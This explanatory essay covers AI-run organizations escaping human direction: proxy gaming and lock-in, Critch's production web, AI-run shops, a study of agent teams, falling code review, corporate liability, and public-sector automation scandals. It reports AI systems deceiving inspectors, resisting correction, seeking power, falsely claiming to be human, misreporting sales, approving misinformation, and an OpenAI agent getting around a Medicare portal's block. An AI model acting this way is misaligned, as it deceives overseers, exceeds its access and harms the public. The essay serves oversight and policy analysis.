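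Burglary is a favourable example because victims usually know it happened. A law meant to make the economy fairer is much harder to judge, since people may disagree about the result even ten years later. All these measures require someone to recognize the true outcome eventually, and they are weakest for the goals Christiano worries about most.

### Would existing institutions correct the proxies?

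Critics doubt that people would let bad proxies run for long. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues that people generally notice when a new method is solving the wrong problem. Its example is George Dantzig, who invented a practical method for solving large optimization problems in the late 1940s. When he used it to plan his diet, it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, and he ignored the advice.

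Dantzig could see that his computed diet was wrong before he followed it, because it called for a tank of vinegar. An agent that acts on its own may do damage before anyone reads its plan, and the results of a bad proxy can look like success. The city's residents would see a 40% fall in burglaries and no error as obvious as the vinegar.

Ngo argues that many bad proxies hurt the organizations that optimize them. A company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth, and a company that tricks its customers loses them later. He makes an exception for organizations whose success depends on politicians who look only at simple numbers. That exception covers many public services, since a police force that misleads the public doesn't go bankrupt. Christiano replies that long-term survival and wealth are measurable too. On his view, competition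 would produce companies that are very good at surviving and growing, but would not ensure that they benefit anyone.

The objection is strong for slow changes with visible results. Governments have reduced pollution by taxing and regulating it, even though companies still aim for profit. The objection becomes weaker as AI development speeds up. If the city needed three years to discover and replace a bad measure and the company updated its agents every six months, the agents would go through six versions before each replacement. Christiano thinks it plausible that people will not invest heavily in alignment until five to ten years before technological change becomes explosive.

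### Could the damage become permanent?

Some researchers accept that bad proxies could do a lot of harm but think the harm would become permanent only if AI systems also sought power. Fossil fuels, for example, are hard to give up, but they do not resist being replaced, so people can keep working on alternatives for as long as it takes. Ngo similarly asks why people could not keep researching alignment and replace the agents with better ones, and suggests the reason may be that the agents would not let them.

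Clarke had already described five mechanisms that could lock in the damage:

1. *Short-term incentives.* A police chief who abandoned a misleading measure would see recorded crime rise, which could end her career, even if every department would benefit from abandoning it together.
2. *Regulatory capture.* People who profit from the proxy lobby against reform.
3. *Genuine ambiguity.* Supporters can point to excellent statistics, while critics may have only a vague feeling that life could be better.
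4. *Dependency and deskilling.* A city that has closed its detective school cannot quickly return to human detectives.
5. *Opposition.* AI systems resist changes that would lower their scores. A narrow system might do this only in small ways, but a more general one could divide its critics' attention or cut funding for research on better goals.

Clarke supports the list with historical cases. The best match is the colonization of New Zealand, where Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, and trade at first made the Māori richer. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and recommends looking for cases in which the mechanisms did not lead to lock-in.

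The New Zealand case partly supports the critics. Trade and dependence weakened the Māori, but their loss became lasting because the British used force to achieve their own aims. Shah also considers dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in, and the other three less important. Without opposition, people could in principle undo the damage, even if it took a century.

However, AI systems may not remain passive for a century. The first four mechanisms could keep bad proxies in place while AI systems take over more of the police, the courts and the economy. If those systems later began to seek power, the subject of Part II of Christiano's post, they would already control much of what people would need to stop them. Christiano thinks the slow scenario may end abruptly, when people try to replace the systems and fail. Audits, surveys and trained human staff would therefore be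 most valuable before that point, while the main opponents of reform are still people whose careers and profits depend on the proxy.

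## How AI-run organizations drift from human direction

In the burglary example, managers could still change the instructions of the company's agents, and the city could cancel the company's contract. In an AI-run organization, people may formally keep such powers while AI systems make nearly all the decisions. Critch's production web is the best-known account of what might happen if most of the economy worked this way.

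### The production web

In the first story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's accounts, messages and working habits and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes between staff. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so most firms automate management. Automated firms in construction, property, materials and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they can close deals faster than firms run by people. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous payments.

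People have little reason to object, since goods are plentiful and cheap. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without useful records. Competition law judges firms by how they treat consumers, so low prices make harm hard to prove. Even board members can't tell whether their firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

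Critch tells the story four times with different details.

| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first and engineers later |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first and managers later |
| 1c | Banks automate to keep up; governments demand detailed reports, but firms move to countries with looser rules |
| 1d | Automated organizations that trade in a new digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150 |

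The ending is always the same, which Critch attributes to a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that continues when a participant is disrupted and doesn't depend on who carries out which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others walk on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because any company, bank or country that slows down loses ground to its rivals. Shutting down one dangerous system or reforming one company would therefore just leave its business to a rival.

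The four stories can illustrate this claim but are not evidence for it, because one author wrote them all to end the same way. They also depend on competition staying fierce for years, with no large group of countries agreeing to limit it.

### Drift inside one organization

An organization can drift from human direction even if every person in it behaves reasonably. Imagine a county that lets AI agents run its roads agency. The council asks for safe roads at a reasonable cost, and a human director has to approve every repair contract.

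Human review weakens first. The AI agents save money by splitting large contracts into small ones, so the director has 400 contracts to review each week instead of ten, and she reads only the most expensive.

The council's goal also changes as the agents delegate it. The lead agent tells a purchasing agent to minimize the price of each pothole repair, and the purchasing agent chooses a cheap filling that crumbles in the first frost. It has followed its instructions, which included nothing about safety. The price per repair has become a proxy for good roads, although nobody on the council chose that measure.

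The records then become too long to read. If each contract leaves 60 pages of messages between agents, the agency produces 24,000 pages a week. The director can open any page but can read only a tiny fraction of them, so she asks an agent for a summary.

Eventually the council sees only what the agents report. Its monthly chart shows a 30% rise in road repairs, partly because the agents have filled the same potholes twice. The council could send someone to check the roads, but the chart gives it no reason to.

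### Could an automated firm still serve its owners?

Christiano objected to Critch's story in the comments. He argued that a firm whose AI systems served its shareholders well could also be fully automated, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as the firms in the story, but it would pass the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked when such a firm would begin to act against its owners, and why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't warn the board about where things were heading. To him, the firms in the story seemed misaligned in the ordinary sense.

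Christiano also thought that firms could look after people at too small a cost to lose the competition. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99% of her income, while you reinvest 95% and live on the rest. He estimated that your share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is even smaller. Your wealth would have grown by a factor of

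10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900

so you would still have about 69% of your original share.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a firm's automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree on a common limit, and competition law may make agreement harder.

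Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board happy while moving away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment, so the dispute is partly about what "misalignment" means. Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement might be over how hard it is to check and correct a system. If a small team could do this in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned, and competition would explain why nobody did it. If checking and correcting the system took a large part of the effort that went into training it, better alignment methods would be the obvious remedy.

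The two views imply different institutional measures. If Christiano is right, a law would help most by enabling owners to control their own firms, for example by giving shareholders independent information and the power to replace an automated chief executive. Owners would want this control anyway, so the law would serve their interests. His argument applies less to people who own no shares, since a firm could serve its shareholders perfectly and give everyone else nothing.

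In Critch's view, the measure has to apply to all competitors. Suppose regular board meetings cut a firm's growth from 20% to 17% a year (invented figures). If only one firm held them, it would be about 22% smaller than its rivals after ten years. If every firm had to hold them, none would fall behind the others. But if only one country required them, its firms could still lose to foreign ones, as in version 1c.

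A third commenter doubted that governments would let the process continue to human extinction, because the few most powerful states control the largest AI companies and have gone to war over much less. Critch still gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system. These were personal estimates from 2021, made without a formal model.

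### Shops run by AI

Small experiments show how AI systems run a business today. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run an office vending business.

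For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop money too. The shop began to make a profit, though Cash may have hurt more than it helped.

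Anthropic says Cash was weak partly because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and so shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one of these exchanges, Cash reported sales of $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents. An owner who relied on such reports would have had trouble telling which results were real.

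Making Claudius follow procedures worked better than having another AI supervise it. When Anthropic required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, it quoted higher prices and promised more realistic delivery times. This suggests that a regulator might achieve more by requiring specific checks than by requiring one AI system to supervise another.

Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses to run. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that works like a chief executive and oversees other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. When its café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

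| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | Luna, on Claude | Mona, on Google's Gemini |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| Early result | Down $62,000 after about four months | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 spent in about a month |
| Typical failure | Approved every request for time off | Forgot what it had already ordered |

Luna's leniency sometimes left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that employees arrived late 27 times and Luna's only response was to tell them not to worry. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" more than usual. In Stockholm, Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). It also bought 120 eggs for a café with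 no stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The early losses included set-up costs, but the café was still struggling in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

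People did more in these businesses than the label "AI-run" suggests. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founders signed the San Francisco lease and helped with permits. The company also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in the voice of its AI, Luna, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. That claim illustrates the reporting problem because it comes from the system whose independence is in question.

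None of these shops would have survived the competition Critch describes. Their mistakes were also easy for staff to spot, such as the eggs, which the baristas could see. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes the founders as saying they want to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. So far, the shops mainly show that a physical business needs people who notice mistakes and can correct them.

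### Teams of agents compared with single agents

AI agents that behave well individually can still behave badly as an organization. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

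In ten tasks, an imaginary consultancy had to write a business plan. The researchers based the tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalized companies, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. The team's agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst and emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion. Another AI model then gave each plan two scores from 1 to 7, one for business value and an "ethics score" for how well the plan followed Anthropic's published principles.

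The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned perfect ethics scores, but excluding refusals still left a gap of 2.27 points. Human raters who scored 74 of the plans without knowing who had written them also found the teams' plans less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' plans.

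In the transcripts, goals changed as agents delegated them, much as in the roads agency. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. Some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it even though the reviewer's own design was more balanced. A reviewer like this adds little protection and may make the other agents less careful.

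The newer Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings:

| Setting | Teams' ethics shortfall, Opus 4.1 | Teams' ethics shortfall, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

These figures are on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano could take some encouragement from the first two rows, where a better-aligned model made a better-aligned organization without any change in competition. The third row shows that this doesn't always happen. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap, but sometimes for unhelpful reasons. GPT-4.1 scored poorly even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

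The study covers a few models, and the newest Claude model it tested dates from November 2025. The researchers designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so the results don't measure how often real companies' agents face such conflicts. The practical lesson is that a regulator should test the whole team of agents, since approving the model may not be enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more generally that a group of agents may not accept correction even if each member does.

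### How far delegation has gone

Software companies have handed far more work to AI than shops have. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is for August and counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. It is Anthropic's claim about itself, based on ratings by its own models.

Better evidence exists on how delegation affects review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study measures output in *pull requests*, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for approval. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

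The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By the end, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. The share reviewed by a human had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically had risen from about 19% to 84%. If the total number of pull requests doubled in that time, the number with no human review rose nearly sixfold. People also increasingly approved changes without comment.

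He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in fixes after approval. This could mean that the code was as good as before and much of the old review had been unnecessary, or that people who looked less closely found fewer faults. Some faults also take years to appear. The company was unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited use of the tools, so most firms have probably moved more slowly.

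Publicly visible code shows a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written ones. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among a group they call fleet operators, a name that suggests people running many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

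When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder than before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. An organization can therefore have conscientious reviewers and still leave a growing share of decisions unreviewed.

### Signs that a board or minister could check

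**The share of decisions that people reverse** is easy to count but hard to interpret, because a low share may mean that the AI system is good or that nobody is checking. The flat reversal rate at He and colleagues' company fits either explanation. A second team can help to show which is right by taking a random sample of decisions and making them again from the original files. Suppose the roads agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and its staff reverse 20. If the second team would reverse 12 of 300 sampled decisions, or 4%, there are probably about 400 bad decisions a month, and the staff are catching one in twenty. With such a small sample, the true number could be from about 200 to 700, but even at 200 the staff would be missing nine out of ten.

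**The time spent on each review** indicates whether officials read what they approve. An average can hide the problem because a few long reviews may balance hundreds of instant ones, so it is better to compare each approval with the time needed to read the document. A 3,000-word contract takes about 12 minutes at 250 words a minute, so an official who approves it in 40 seconds has not read it. The minister could ask what share of contracts officials approve faster than anyone could read them. A manager who knows about this test might leave documents open on the screen, so the second team's results are a useful check on the times.

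A drill is needed to find out **whether staff could still run the organization by hand**. The roads agency could switch off its agents for a week and count how many urgent repairs its staff arrange. If it normally needs 40 and they manage 60, the council can safely shut the agents down. If they manage only 25 a year later, the council still has the legal power to shut the agents down, but using it would leave dangerous roads unrepaired. The drill should come with little warning, or the agents could do the week's work in advance. Staff should also have to explain some recent decisions without an agent's help, since they may be able to arrange repairs without understanding how the agency sets its budget.

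As with the burglary audit, all three figures need to come from records that the agents can't edit. A minister has an advantage over a board because she can compare organizations. If review times collapse at one company while its competitors' stay steady, the likely cause is that company's management, and its owners can fix it. If they fall across a whole industry at once, Critch's explanation becomes more plausible, and a company that slowed down alone might only lose business to the others.

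## Legal accountability for firms and agencies run largely by AI

The law controls organizations mainly through people. Courts and regulators punish or remove those who knew about a wrong, decided on it or should have checked, and the threat of this makes others more careful. An AI-run organization may have no such person to hold responsible, because its AI agents made the harmful decision, its directors never heard about it, and the agents' developer doesn't know who was harmed.

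Courts can still make the organization itself pay damages. That helps the victims, but it prevents further harm only if someone responds by changing how the organization works.

### Four kinds of liability and one poisoned river

In an invented case, AI agents run a metal-plating firm whose only human director signs the yearly accounts. A filter that removes toxic chromium from the wastewater wears out, and the purchasing agent keeps postponing the replacement to meet a cost target. The scheduling agent detects that inspectors take samples on the first Tuesday of each month, so it runs the dirtiest jobs on other days. After a year, the chromium has reached a village's wells, and the cleanup will cost $5 million.

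Many serious crimes require intent, meaning roughly that the accused wanted a result or knew it would follow. To convict a company, prosecutors usually have to find a person whose state of mind counts as the company's. Under the traditional English rule, that person must be senior enough to be its "directing mind", while US federal courts accept almost any employee acting for the company. The plating firm has nobody who fits either rule. The scheduling agent's logs may look like a plan to deceive the inspectors, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. The director could be guilty if she told the agents to avoid the inspectors, or if she suspected it and deliberately didn't look. If she never thought about it, she is probably safe from any charge that requires intent, so directors have a reason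 not to ask what their agents are doing.

*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The US judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm:

B < P × L

Suppose independent water tests would have cost the firm $60,000 a year (B), and without them there was a 2% chance each year (P) of $5 million in damage (L). The expected damage is $100,000 a year, more than the tests would have cost, so the firm was negligent. The director might reply that no other plating firm pays for such tests. Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932 from the owners of tugboats that sailed into a storm without working radios. He reasoned that a whole industry can be careless, and a court could apply the same reasoning to an industry in which nobody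 reviews AI decisions. But the villagers would have to show that reasonable supervision would have prevented the poisoning, and the evidence might be spread over millions of messages between agents.

Under *strict liability*, the victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The US Superfund law of 1980, for example, generally makes the owner or operator of a site pay to clean up hazardous waste, however careful it was. This suits AI-run firms best, because it makes no difference whether a person or a program chose to release the chromium. But a firm cannot pay more than it has:

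expected liability = P × min(L, assets)

If the plating firm has only $1 million in assets, its expected liability is $20,000 a year instead of $100,000. An agent that maximizes the owner's profits would then skip the $60,000 tests. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof*. An owner with ten factories can create the problem on purpose by putting each one in a separate company.

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer answer for the wrongs its employees commit at work. If a human foreman had hidden the pollution, the firm would have to pay even if the director had supervised him well. However, Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that only a person can be a principal or an agent in US agency law, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. There may also be no wrong for the employer to answer for, since a program cannot itself be negligent.

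Courts can avoid this difficulty by treating the AI system as the company's tool and its output as the company's own act. A tribunal in British Columbia did much the same in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that judges are unlikely to accept the airline's argument.

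Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. In California, the plating firm would therefore be unable to defend itself by blaming its scheduling agent, but the law would not make it any more able to pay the villagers.

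### Companies without people

Most countries' company laws assume that people are in charge, and some require it. Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person (a human being). The UK requires each company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Software therefore cannot replace every director of these companies, but neither rule prevents a human director from approving whatever software recommends.

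People found ways to satisfy such rules on paper long before AI. In 1998, a review for the British government estimated that residents of Sark, a Channel Island with fewer than 600 people, held around 15,000 company directorships. A few residents each held well over a thousand, so their companies had a human director, but one who could not have supervised them all.

Delaware's rule also does not cover limited liability companies (LLCs), a more flexible form whose owners, called members, can agree on almost any system of management. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, credits the law professor Shawn Bayern with demonstrating in 2014 that anyone could give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of an LLC. Bayern's method has four steps:

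1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She gives the company money and whatever else it needs.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The program would still not be a legal person. But through the company it could own property, sign contracts and sue, and no human would have the right to overrule it.

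One objection is that many statutes dissolve an LLC that has no members, often after 90 days. The founder may be able to change this in the operating agreement, or she could set up two companies that own each other, so that each always has a member. Other critics expect the courts to step in. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects three versions of this objection: that his reading of the statutes goes too far beyond legal experience, that judges will fear a robot takeover, and that the law exists to promote human rights. His case is stronger on what the statutes allow than on what a judge would do with an ownerless company that had poisoned a river.

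LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's conclusion and found it alarming. LoPucki argues that companies with no human controllers would prosper first and most in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-controlled companies is greatest. One plausible reason is that nobody in such a company fears prison. The algorithm would also trade under the company's identity, so customers and banks need not discover that they were dealing with an algorithm. LoPucki adds that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. The US made this harder to find out in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their real owners.

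A company's lack of members may not make much difference. A criminal algorithm could use a company with a human owner who asks no questions, as criminals already do. Someone must also provide a memberless company's first money and computers, and investigators may be able to trace that person. An AI-run firm with a thousand shareholders who never look at it would be almost as free of human direction, and such firms would be far more common. A ban on memberless companies would be sensible and impose little burden, but it would not address the larger problem of firms whose owners don't supervise them.

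*How to Count AIs* would instead give AI-run companies a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. This would make each action traceable to a human owner, much as an agent identifier would. The A-corp would also own the computing power its AI systems need. The article predicts that those systems would share control only with others that have the same goals, so each company would come to behave like a single actor that responds sensibly to fines. This might make the company easier to deter, but if its goals were misaligned, the law would have helped a consistent adversary own computing power.

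### Proposals for making someone answerable

**A named responsible officer.** The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, requires a bank to give each senior manager a written list of responsibilities. Regulators must approve the managers in advance. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent the breach, even if she did not know about it.

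A regulator has already applied the regime to a technology failure. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that did not work properly, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not properly checking that the bank's main supplier was ready. The plating firm could have an officer similarly accountable for waste water, who could not excuse herself by saying the agents made the decision.

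An AI-run firm could reduce the requirement for an accountable officer to a formality by paying a retired engineer to hold the title and take the blame. A regulator could make that harder by refusing anyone who already held the post at many firms, and by checking that the officer could stop the AI agents without asking permission. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter. In 1975, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, even though he had delegated its cleaning to others, but he was fined only $250.

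**Compulsory insurance** deals with firms that cannot pay. If the plating firm had to insure itself for the full $5 million, a premium that covered only the expected damage would be $100,000 a year. If water tests reduced the chance of a spill from 2% to 0.2%, that premium would fall to $10,000. The firm would save $90,000 in premiums by spending $60,000 on tests, so its agents would have a reason to order them even if no human were watching. This works only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. Insurance would give firms little reason to take care if they all paid the same premium or if the law required only $500,000 of cover.

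**Minimum human staffing** would keep people in the organization who could notice signs of harm, such as dead fish, or refuse an order. For example, a law could require a plating firm to employ two qualified chemists on every shift. The firm might comply but have them only click "approve", so the law would also need to protect their power to stop production and test whether they still understood the plant.

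In September 2026, California took a narrower approach by banning employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban gives workers a person to argue with, but it will achieve little if one manager confirms 200 dismissals in an afternoon based on summaries the AI wrote.

**Audit and record duties** would let investigators find out later what the agents did and who could have stopped them. Audits usually become a formality when the auditor relies on documents the company supplies. Wirecard, a German payments firm, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion it claimed to hold turned out to be missing. For years, its auditors had accepted documents from a trustee instead of asking the banks directly. Similarly, an auditor of the plating firm should sample the river water rather than rely on the agents' reports about it.

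The **power to suspend or dissolve** a company does not depend on anyone's guilt. A regulator could order the plating firm to stop releasing waste on the day the chromium appeared and find out why later. But no regulator would dare to use this power on a company society cannot do without, for example if the same agents ran the region's water supply. Since 2010, US law has required the largest banks to plan for their own orderly failure. A similar law could require an essential AI-run firm to keep such a plan, with people ready to take over. Dissolution ends only the company's legal existence, so someone still has to take control of its accounts and machines, or the agents may carry on under another name.

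**AI agents that obey the law** would reduce the need to find a guilty human afterwards. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit whoever the agents act for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that their argument starts from ordinary agency law, under which human agents keep their own duty to obey the law. A foreman who dumps poison on his employer's orders is guilty himself, so he has a reason to refuse. Replacing him with a program that has no such duty would remove a safeguard that the legal system has always relied on.

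A law-following scheduling agent would not have arranged the dirtiest work around the inspections. But *Legal Alignment* notes that some actions that are harmless when people take them become damaging when AI systems take them at great speed or scale. If 10,000 small plants each released the permitted amount of chromium into the same river on the same night, every agent might have obeyed the law. Courts also disagree about what many laws mean, and an agent could choose whichever reading suited its goal.

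Most importantly, the proposal depends on training that works, so it helps least when the system is misaligned. A misaligned system might behave lawfully in every test, and its developer could then sell it as "law-following" based on those tests. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns against waiting for the problem to solve itself. It cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could credibly make them safe, and notes that this rejection has not happened.

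### Two scandals in public agencies

Shareholders can sell their shares in a badly run firm, but people who depend on a public agency cannot take their tax return or benefit claim elsewhere. In both Australia and the Netherlands, it took a long time to correct an automated agency.

Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often took yearly income from the tax office and divided it by 26. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was $26,000, so the system calculated her income as $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It then billed her for benefits she had been entitled to. To challenge the bill, she might have to find payslips that were several years old.

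The Dutch tax agency automated a different step, using a risk model to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. Officials then reviewed the claims by hand, but the model's output did not include the reason it had picked someone. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted a harsh reading of the law under which a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefits.

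| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Automated step | Estimating income and sending out debts | Choosing whom to investigate |
| People harmed | About 433,000, with at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts | Tens of thousands of parents, many of whom lost homes or jobs |
| Internal legal warning | 2014, before the scheme began | 2017 |
| Turning point | The government conceded in court in November 2019 | The government resigned in January 2021 |
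| Who paid | The state, through refunds and compensation | The state, through compensation |

In Australia, a royal commission reported in 2023 on who was responsible. The following year, a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the public service's code of conduct. The government could not impose penalties under the code on those who had already left. In the Netherlands, the whole cabinet resigned, but Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister and formed a new government a year later. The data protection authority fined the tax agency €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state.

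Both agencies still employed thousands of people, so neither case shows what an agency without them would do. But the cases show that human approval and courts can fail at the same time for years. In both countries, government lawyers had warned in writing that what the government was doing, or planned to do, was unlawful. Their superiors did not act on the warnings, but the documents later helped investigators establish who had known. An agency run by AI might have no lawyer to write such a memo. A law-following agent could write one, provided it read the statute itself rather than accepting the department's view that the scheme was legal.

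Reform has also been slow. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor them. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report*, a Senate committee later had to urge the government to carry out both.

### The Medicare portal: a test of notification

People and organizations can be held accountable for an incident only if someone reports it. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent found a way around a block after the site refused it certain information. It read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records,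 and the government called the impact minor.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Period | Who did not know | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | OpenAI and Australia | At most 55 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | Australia | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 9 days |

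The first delay, before OpenAI found the breach, was the longest. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Australia had not noticed the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why, according to his statement in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI then waited about four weeks because it wanted to finish its investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to a public inbox for security tips, which Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked once a day. Staff read it on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to test its claims the following Monday.

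If Australia had required companies to report such incidents within 72 hours of discovery, as European law does for breaches of personal data, OpenAI's notice would have arrived by 15 August. That is about 26 days earlier than it did, but still 58 days after the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, so they would need a duty to search their agents' logs regularly. The rule would also need an office staffed to read reports at any hour.

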